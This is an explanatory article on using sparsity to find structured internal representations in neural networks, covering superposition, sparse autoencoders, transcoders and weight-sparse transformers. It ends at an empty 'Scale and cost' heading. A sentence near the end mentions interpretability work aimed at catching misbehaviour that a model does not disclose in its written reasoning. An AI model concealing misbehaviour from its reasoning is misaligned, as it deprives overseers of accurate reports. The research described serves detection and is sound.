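# Sparsity and other constraints for producing structured internal representations in neural networks

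## What structure inside a neural network means, and why training leaves it open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The loss does not measure the network's activations, the many intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, so two networks can give the same answers with quite different activations. One network might use a single number to track whether a picture contains a curve, while another might spread the same information over hundreds of numbers, none of which means much alone. People who want to check a network, repair it or learn something from it would much prefer the first kind. The most popular way of looking for this kind of structure is sparsity, the requirement that only a few numbers out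 of many are nonzero at any one time.

### Neurons, features and superposition

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function between layers, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

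Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, mapping its vector to a wide row of neurons and then back to the stream's size. "Neuron" normally means one unit in this row. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, because no activation function acts on them one at a time.

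A feature is a unit of what a network represents, such as a curve, the gender of a noun, or a reference to a particular person. Some neurons each represent a single feature. For example, early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report the same of attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

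One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration. Its toy network uses a matrix to compress a list of made-up features into a shorter hidden vector, and is trained to rebuild the list using the same matrix transposed, a constant offset and a ReLU. The network keeps only as many features as it has hidden dimensions when most features are active most of the time, but it keeps more when each feature is rarely active.

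The best way to pack three equally important features into two hidden dimensions is an equilateral triangle, with feature A along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction. If only A is active, at strength 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference, which occurs because the features share the space. Both are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the output is exactly 1, 0, 0. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the hidden vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come back at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and all three outputs are zero.

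Whether this helps depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active independently in 1% of inputs, exactly one is active in about 2.9% of inputs, and two or more in about 0.03%. The network can then represent a third feature with occasional errors. In larger toy models, Elhage and colleagues found features arranged in pentagons and tetrahedra as well as triangles, with abrupt changes between arrangements as sparsity changed. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute how far superposition explains the MLP neurons of real language models.

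Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, though people often use the words as synonyms. A network with two features and two hidden units can represent both features without superposition, yet each unit can still respond to both if the features lie at an angle to the units' axes.

### Why the loss does not fix the internals

Often the loss does not determine that angle. Suppose a layer has two hidden units and no activation function, and unit one responds to redness and unit two to roundness. An input that is red but not round puts the units at (5, 0). The next layer weights them 2 and 1, so its output is 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 10. Rotating the hidden vector by about 53 degrees turns (5, 0) into (3, 4), and rotating the next layer's weights by the same angle turns (2, 1) into (0.4, 2.2). The output is still 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10, and it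 is unchanged for every other input too. The loss is therefore the same, but each unit is now polysemantic, responding to both redness and roundness, even though the layer has no superposition.

A two-layer linear network outputs W₂W₁x. Inserting any invertible matrix Q and its inverse, as W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, leaves the output unchanged but changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x. Q can be a rotation, but other choices can change the activations more drastically. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far this freedom extends. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solve the task while producing hidden activations that draw an elephant when plotted as points. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to input noise did not remove the freedom. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights did restrict it,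 as did choosing the smallest weights that solve the task. Choosing the smallest weights fixes how similar any two inputs look inside the network, but the hidden activations can still be rotated together, so the axes remain undetermined.

The residual stream of a transformer has the same freedom, since every layer reads and writes it through a matrix that can absorb a rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* on a language model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike. They applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream and the reverse rotation to every matrix that writes to it. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

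But training had not picked the axes at random. In a typical layer of the original model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, whereas randomly chosen directions would have spread large features evenly over all of them. Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They came to suspect Adam, a standard training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately, but they did not consider the question settled. If they are right, a detail of the optimiser that nobody chose for this purpose concentrated the extreme values in a few coordinates.

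An activation function removes the freedom to rotate. In the example, an input that is round but not red is at (0, 5). If a ReLU follows the two units, the rotation sends this input to (−4, 3), the ReLU changes that to (0, 3), and rotating back gives (2.4, 1.8) instead of (0, 5). The units' axes now differ from all other directions, and researchers say the layer has a privileged basis. In the toy models, a ReLU on the hidden layer was enough to align features with neurons, often one to one as long as the features were not too sparse.

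A network's function does not uniquely determine its internals. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) showed that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of changes preserves the function, and all of them come down to three operations on the hidden activations. One can add neurons whose effects cancel or go unused, duplicate a neuron and divide its contribution among the copies, or scale a neuron up and correct for it in the next layer. As a result, networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between their representations of the inputs. Extra width increases this freedom, and modern networks have a lot of extra width. Under suitable conditions, selecting the solution with the smallest norm restores a unique pattern.

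### What breaks the tie

Something besides the loss on outputs must therefore determine which representation the network learns. This could be the activation function or an architectural constraint. For example, a layer that sets all but its ten largest activations to zero cannot hold a dense representation, whatever the data. The developer can also add a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

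The two usual measures of sparsity are L0, which counts the non-zero entries of a vector, and L1, which sums their absolute values. In the rotation example, (5, 0) has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 5, while (3, 4) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 7, so both measures are lower for the tidy layer. The sum of squares is 25 for both vectors, so it doesn't distinguish them. L0 is closer to what people mean by sparsity, but it changes only in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient for training, so people commonly use L1 instead.

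That preference depends on the data. If redness and roundness always occurred together at equal strength, a typical input would sit at (5, 5), with an L1 of 10. Rotating by 45 degrees would move it to (7.1, 0), with an L1 of 7.1, so the penalty would favour a single unit for "red and round". L1 also falls if a layer shrinks all its activations and the next layer scales them back up, so a working version has to constrain the weights too. In the toy models, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations eliminated superposition but raised the loss.

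### Shaping a network versus taking one apart

Sparsity can be introduced at two different points. A developer can apply a sparsity penalty while training the network, which changes the network. Or a researcher can leave a trained network unchanged and train a second model to rewrite its activations in sparse form. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the second approach, rebuilding another network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues draw much the same line between models that are interpretable by design and reverse engineering, in which researchers decompose a trained network, describe what the parts do, and then test the descriptions.

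Shaping a network during training may make it perform worse. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people so obscure that they presumably appear in fewer than one token in a million. Superposition lets a model store such rare features without giving each one its own dimension, so removing it could have the same effect as shrinking the model. Decomposing a finished network doesn't change the network, but the sparsity is then a property of the description. Showing that the network computes with the pieces in the description takes a further test, such as ablation, which means switching a piece off and seeing how the output changes.

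Constraints during training can also be combined with decomposition afterwards. At the end of training, the amount of superposition should be near the point where slightly more or less of it barely changes the loss. Elhage and colleagues infer that a light penalty could remove some superposition with almost no increase in loss, leaving a network that is easier to decompose.

### Description length

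One reason to prefer a sparse account of a network is that it can be shorter to describe. Description length is the number of bits needed to state a code plus whatever the code leaves unexplained. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this idea to sparse autoencoders and treats sparsity as a special case of a more general rule, that the more concise of two equally good explanations is preferable. Using fewer active entries usually shortens a description, but the sparsest code does not always have the shortest one.

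A sparse code can take far more space to write out than a rule that gives the same answers. One example is adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. A lookup table with one entry for each of the 12,769 possible pairs is as sparse as a code can be, because exactly one entry is active at a time. Writing out its answers takes roughly 87,000 bits, while the rule "add, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" fits on one line.

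### Adding on a circle

Researchers have trained many small networks on this task, modular addition, and found that the networks arrange the numbers in circles. This is the best-known case of structure that nobody put there. One might have expected the networks to add the way a child would, adding the digits, carrying where necessary and subtracting 113 at the end if needed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the slide rule, which lays numbers out along a line, as another method one might have expected.

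An ordinary clock shows how that can work. Each hour is 30 degrees, with 12 at zero. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock, take 10 as 300 degrees and 3 as 90 degrees. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same place as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. A network has no protractor, but it can hold each number as a point whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. Ten is (0.5, −0.87) and three is (0, 1). The school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum then give

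- cosine: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
- sine: (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

and the point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. The right answer, 1, scores 1, but its neighbour 2 scores 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees, helps. There the right answer again scores 1 and the neighbour scores −0.87, so the totals are 2 and 0.

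Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this pattern in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The network used five circles, each turning at its own rate, or frequency. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. These deletions are much stronger evidence than a plot, because they show that the network depends on the circles and on little else.

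The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and first memorised them, scoring perfectly on those and badly on the rest. It got the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Memorising and rotating fit the training pairs about equally well, so the training data alone did not determine which method the network used. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, which penalises large weights. Their networks never switched without it or some other regulariser.

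Later papers revised the details of this mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks add angles as on a clock, while others average the two points, giving a point inside the circle. The averages of all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. This is difficult for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre, where all the lines meet. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined trained networks of both supposed kinds and found the same flat disc in the first layer of neurons, as expected if both simply add the two points as vectors. They conclude that the pure clock circuit does not arise naturally in practice. Later work still supports the circles themselves. In the experiments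 of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron settled on a single frequency in every training run.

This is what "structured yet non-anthropomorphic" means. The representation is orderly and compact, and it serves the network's computation, but it did not come from a list of human concepts and is not how people are taught to add. A non-anthropomorphic representation can still be intelligible, and anyone who can read a clock can follow this one once somebody has found it. Finding it took a lot of manual work, even though the network was tiny and the mathematics of the task was known in advance.

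### The question and the main views

Researchers disagree about whether sparsity is enough to find or produce representations this orderly in networks where nobody knows the answer beforehand, and about what else might do it. Supporters of sparse dictionaries hold that a network's features are numerous, rarely active and roughly linear, so a sparse autoencoder can recover them after training. Others would make the weights sparse during training, leaving few connections and small circuits that a person can trace. Researchers who favour subspaces look for small groups of directions, because no single direction can capture cases like the circle. Defenders of ordinary neurons think existing networks are much easier to interpret than people assume. Critics of ordinary training believe it splits single concepts into redundant pieces and tangles unrelated ones together. If they are right, the network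 needs repair before any decomposition can help much. Some would replace sparsity with other penalties, such as penalties on large weights or long descriptions. Others would build the structure into the architecture so that disorderly solutions cannot occur.

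## The case for sparse autoencoders

The argument for sparse autoencoders starts from the observation that most concepts rarely come up. A language model may represent Arabic script, DNA sequences and many thousands of other things, but any one token involves very few of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model whose training tokens were only 0.13% Arabic script. A good description of an activation can therefore list only the few concepts present and the strength of each.

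The saving can be large. Recording the activations of 512 neurons at 8 bits each takes 4,096 bits. If ten entries from a 4,096-entry dictionary are enough, each takes 12 bits to identify and 8 bits for its strength, for a total of 200 bits plus a correction for whatever the ten entries miss. The dictionary takes up space too, but the same one is used for billions of activations.

Supporters think this short description is probably also close to what the network is doing. Superposition works only because features are rarely active together, and a researcher who searches for rarely active directions relies on that same property. The argument depends on features being directions whose contributions add up. Word vectors are the classic evidence for this, since adding and subtracting them can give meaningful results (king minus man plus woman is close to queen).

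However, counting bits has not worked for choosing between real dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues tried to pick the one with the lowest total information, but the totals did not predict which dictionaries looked interpretable. Some dictionaries with little error and hundreds of active entries per input had lower totals than sparser ones.

### From photographs to language models

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used an algorithm to learn a dictionary of patterns that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. Although the algorithm had no built-in information about edges, the patterns it learned were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to.

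*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) gives the sparse coding objective as ‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, summed over the data, where x is a patch, D is the dictionary and α is the list of strengths, most of them zero. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much sparsity counts. Training alternates between finding the best α for each patch and improving D.

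Sparsity can make it possible to recover a long list of features from a shorter vector. Without it, infinitely many lists fit the same vector. If at most K of N features are active and their directions are suitably spread out, about K log(N/K) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For 10 active features out of 4,096, the formula gives about 60 dimensions times the constant.

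Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, first tried a more direct approach, training language models with sparse activations, in some cases allowing only one active neuron at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they describe a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model is right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that fires for either of the first two features does better, because the model then always guesses between two tokens and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

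The loss that language models train on rewards mixing features. A second network trained only to reconstruct activations uses squared error, which need not reward mixing in the same way. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model unchanged and trained an SAE on its activations. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had just published a similar approach.

### One pass through a sparse autoencoder

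An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation x̂:

- encoder: f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
- decoder: x̂ = Df + b
- training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Each latent has a row of weights in E and a column in D, and the column is the latent's direction. The vector b is an offset, the same for every input, that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The vector c shifts each latent's reading up or down. Training adjusts E, D, b and c together. It holds every direction at length 1 so that the SAE can't lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging D.

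The triangle from the toy model can serve as a tiny dictionary, with A = (1, 0) for Arabic script, B = (−0.5, 0.87) for biology and C = (−0.5, −0.87) for computer code. Suppose E uses the same directions, c is zero and b is (0.1, 0.2). An Arabic token produces the activation (2.1, 0.4).

1. Subtracting b leaves (2, 0.2).
2. The dot products with A, B and C are 2, −0.83 and −1.17.
3. The ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, so only the Arabic latent is active.
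4. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + (0.1, 0.2) = (2.1, 0.2).

The reconstruction is off by 0.2 in the second coordinate, so the squared error is 0.04. With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the total loss is 0.84.

Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at an SAE with 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, which they trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Some latents stopped firing during training, so the researchers periodically reset these to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million test examples.

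Classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each input, whereas an SAE has to compute its code in one step. The triangle shows how this limits the SAE. To read A as exactly 1 whether it occurs alone, with B or with C, the encoder's weights for A must give zero on both B and C. In two dimensions only all-zero weights do that, and then the reading cannot depend on A either. A search given A + B = (0.5, 0.87) would find the sparsest non-negative code for that vector, which has A and B at strength 1. O'Neill and Klindt prove more generally that a one-step encoder must fall short of the best sparse code even when compressed sensing guarantees that a search could find it.

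Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over a stronger method partly because they worried that an exhaustive search could find features the language model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as an MLP layer. This argument applies better to their one-layer model than to a deep network, where later layers provide many more steps for separating the features in an activation.

### Shrinkage and the designs that followed

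The L1 penalty depends on how strong a latent is as well as whether it is active. In the example, lowering the Arabic latent from 2 to 1.8 raises the squared error to 0.08 but cuts the penalty to 0.72, so the loss falls from 0.84 to 0.80. For a latent considered alone, the loss is lowest when its strength is λ/2 below the true value, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

The subtraction also helps if interference gives another latent a false reading of 0.15, because subtracting 0.2 removes it. But an SAE of this kind cannot remove faint readings without also understating strong ones, and a larger λ strengthens both effects.

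TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty, keep the k largest readings and set the rest to zero. With k = 1, readings of 2 and 0.15 become 2 and 0. The drawback is that a simple token gets as many active latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead, so the number can vary from token to token.

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold. Readings below the threshold become zero and readings above it stay unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 again gives 2 and 0. The usual penalty is L0, which is the same whether an active latent is 2 or 1.8, so it does not push the value down. Training uses an approximate gradient for L0 near the threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that penalises the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target, which lets researchers choose the sparsity in advance.

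Matryoshka SAEs address absorption, a fault in which a general latent stays inactive whenever a more specific one covers the case. An ordinary SAE can use fewer active latents this way. A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. For example, the smallest dictionary might contain the first thousand latents, the next the first four thousand, and so on. The loss adds up all the reconstruction errors. The early latents tend to learn broad concepts because a small dictionary has no room for rare ones. Gaps in those early latents raise the loss, since the later latents that might fill them are missing from the smaller reconstructions.

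*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven SAE designs by training more than 200 SAEs on two small language models and scoring them on eight measures. One measure swaps latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures, even though they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The original ReLU design did worse than the others on five measures.

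Most earlier work judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could score perfectly and explain nothing, much like the lookup table for modular addition. Real dictionaries had a milder form of this problem. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to explain, but most designs got worse at separating concepts, while Matryoshka SAEs generally got better. On one measure of separation, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage in the smaller of the two models, possibly because that model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

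### Transcoders

An SAE reconstructs an activation, so it can show which concepts are present after a layer but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input x, through a wide, sparse set of latents. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but its error term compares the prediction with MLP(x) instead of x.

The result is a sparse replacement for the layer, and replacements in different layers connect in a simple way. A transcoder latent writes its direction into the residual stream, and a latent in a later layer takes a dot product with the stream. Suppose the dot product between the first latent's direction and the second latent's encoder weights is 0.5. If the first latent is active at strength 2, it directly adds 1 to the second latent's dot product with the stream, whatever else the stream contains. This holds as long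 as the researcher freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling. No fixed number describes how an SAE latent before an ordinary MLP layer affects one after it, because the layer's neurons apply a nonlinear function in between.

Researchers can trace these connections backwards from a predicted token to the latents that raised its probability, and from those to earlier latents. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds such graphs for the Qwen-3 language models, using transcoders with 163,840 latents each.

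Transcoders have two common refinements. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, so its latents don't have to model the part of the layer's behaviour that is already linear. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and every later one, which helps when a network builds the same feature over several layers. McDougall and colleagues found that skip paths improved reconstruction. On a test prompt, cross-layer transcoders also accounted for more of the influence on the output for any given number of latents.

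A replacement for a layer can match its output without working the way the layer does. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for more than half of all latent activations. They also replaced MLP layers with only the layers' most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. This replacement reproduced the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour.

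The same study has a result in favour of transcoders. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching latent and the best-matching neuron, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. This text confirmed that the latent fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Two-word phrases are common as a class but individually rare, and superposition should make such features hard to find by reading neurons one at a time.

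### Are latents easier to understand than neurons?

The 2023 study's best-documented latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic text made up 81% of the tokens on which it was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When it was barely active, the figure was only 25%, so weak activations still mix Arabic with other text. The most closely correlated neuron responded to a mix of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. An SAE trained on a second language model, with a different random starting point, had a latent whose activations correlated with this one at 0.91.

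Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the language model uses the latent. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE was not trained on the model's outputs, so this result is evidence about the network as well as about patterns in the data.

The researchers picked that latent because it was easy to check. For a fairer sample, one of them rated the interpretability of 412 slices of activation from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each slice covered a different range of activation strength, because polysemantic neurons often seem to respond to a single concept when they are most active. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median slice of a latent scored 12. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

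Latents also scored higher than neurons when a language model, Claude, did the evaluation, though the gap was smaller than in the human ratings. Given only a written explanation of a latent, Claude was right 74% of the time about which next tokens the latent promoted, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. These are early results from a one-layer model, and the human ratings come from a single person who worked on the project.

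*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024) reports a much larger comparison, with 481 participants and two image classifiers. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine that barely activated it, and two new ones. The participant then chose the new image that matched the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The unit was a neuron in half of the trials and a dictionary element in the rest.

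| Experiment | Network | Dictionary elements | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II | ResNet50, with matched images | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III | VGG16, with matched images | 81.5% | 77.1% |

In the first experiment, a participant could sometimes pick the right image by noticing that all the contrasting images showed, say, monkeys, without spotting the pattern. In experiments II and III, Colin and colleagues addressed this by choosing contrasting images of the same kinds of object wherever they could, and in ResNet50 the dictionary's lead grew from about 5 to 9 points. Dictionary elements also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no clear trend. The classifiers' decisions depended on the dictionary elements at least as much as on the neurons.

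This is good evidence for learned dictionaries, but only indirect evidence for SAEs. Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that builds activations from non-negative parts, because it is more stable and cannot learn directions that are impossible after a ReLU. They also built a separate ten-element dictionary for each neuron, using the 300 images that activated it most, whereas an SAE learns one dictionary for a whole layer.

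The neurons did far better here than in the 2023 ratings, partly because Colin and colleagues showed only images from the top of each unit's activation range. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Gemma 3 4B, neurons are about as consistent as transcoder latents at their strongest activations but less consistent over the full range. Much of the advantage of a dictionary in language models therefore seems to lie in the weaker activations. Each of those has less effect on the output, but a monitor that checks whether a concept is present at all would still have to handle them.

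More recent work on larger language models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2026) measured how far apart a unit's activations are for different concepts in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. Across five datasets, SAE latents separated concepts better than the models' own units did.

It is harder to say how much of the network a dictionary accounts for. In the 2023 study, replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the loss reduction the layer provides. An SAE with 131,072 latents kept 94.5%. But the rest may come from a long tail of rare features, and each further gain could take many more latents than the last. A high score also does not mean that a person can understand every latent.

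### What supporters now claim

SAEs have become standard tools. Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million latents in a single dictionary. Its SAEs combine JumpReLU with a form of Matryoshka training. Alibaba Cloud has released 14 sets of SAEs for seven of its Qwen models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as valuable.

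The strongest remaining argument for SAEs is that they can discover concepts nobody was looking for. Training a classifier to detect a concept requires someone to think of the concept first and collect examples, whereas an SAE needs no labels. That makes SAEs useful when a model behaves strangely and the cause is unknown. McDougall and colleagues list this kind of debugging among the uses that interest them most, along with tracing large circuits. On this view, a latent is a hypothesis that the researcher still has to test.

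Supporters have mostly given up hoping that a good enough dictionary would completely explain the network. Even in 2023, Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE, and that they are less excited about research into new designs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The team had spent much of the previous year moving away from ambitious reverse engineering, as it describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

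Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) credits SAEs with teaching researchers a great deal, but notes that their outputs still need interpretation and proposes translating activations directly into text. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that the company's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term programme of decomposing models into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

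## The case for sparsity in the weights

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both work with activations, the values a network computes for a given input. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that the field has mostly tried to read models' "thoughts", and that this doesn't immediately explain the computations behind them. Supporters of sparse weights therefore want to simplify the computation itself, which the weights define.

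Counting nonzero weights also narrows the choice among solutions with equal loss. Suppose the two-unit layer from the rotation example receives redness and roundness as its inputs. In the tidy version, each unit reads one input, so the layer has two nonzero incoming weights. After the 53-degree rotation, each unit reads both inputs, so the layer has four. The outputs are identical, and the difference in weight count doesn't depend on which inputs tend to occur together.

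Some researchers train new networks in which almost every weight is zero. Others write the weights of an ordinary trained network as a sum of simple parts, hoping that only a few matter for any one input.

### Training with most weights at zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. In the sparsest ones only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the bet as having many more neurons than usual but giving each only a few dozen connections. A neuron with so few inputs has little opportunity to respond to unrelated things, and spreading one concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections. (Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another sense: they use only some of their blocks for each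 token, but nearly all their weights are nonzero.)

Training is ordinary except that after each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix is limited to two nonzero weights, and three of its entries are 0.90, 0.02 and 0. If an update changes them to 0.89, 0.01 and 0.03, the procedure keeps 0.89 and 0.03. A weight at zero can become nonzero again because it still receives updates. Training starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the limit, usually over the first half of the run.

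Gao and colleagues also limited activations, but only mildly, allowing a quarter of them to be nonzero at each point. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the tradeoff between performance and circuit size. This fits the experience at Anthropic, where networks trained with very sparse activations still had polysemantic neurons. Weight sparsity also made the residual stream's activations sparser without any direct pressure on them.

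### Cutting out a circuit

To measure how tangled the networks were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a line of code should end in a colon. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes.

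The search gives every node a number and keeps the node if its number is positive. An optimiser adjusts the numbers to lower both the task loss and the count of remaining nodes. The procedure deletes a node by mean ablation, which freezes it at its average activation over the training data instead of setting it to zero. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% on the right answer.

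Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense network with the same loss on ordinary text. They were sufficient for the tasks, since they still worked with everything else frozen, and necessary, since removing only the circuit from the full network badly damaged its performance.

One of these circuits closes strings in Python, where a string that opens with a double quote must end with one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

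1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote. Another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single quote.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, which determines the positions it attends to, and the second as its value, which is the information it copies.
3. At the last token, the head multiplies each key by a constant positive number, so it attends to the opening quote and mostly ignores the text in between.
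4. The copied value raises the probability of a closing double quote if it is positive, and of a closing single quote if it is negative.

Suppose the string so far is a double quote followed by two words, with made-up attention scores of 5, 0 and 0. Attention exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the quote gets a weight of about 148/150, or 0.99. If the quote's value is +1, the head writes about +0.99 to the last position. A single quote, with a value of −1, would give about −0.99.

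The key channel, the value channel and the two neurons have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think these connections are few enough that someone could trace the circuit without having the task in mind. However, only some of its nodes have a single meaning across all the training data.

Another circuit closes a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. In 10 tokens, one open bracket averages 0.1 and two average 0.2, but in 40 tokens two average only 0.05. The network should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. The full, unpruned network did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list could also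 cause errors in the full network. These predictions are better evidence than circuit size, because they come from the explanation and hold for the network as trained.

These are favourable cases, though, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day on each and only partly explained the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without the task's data.

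### Scale and cost

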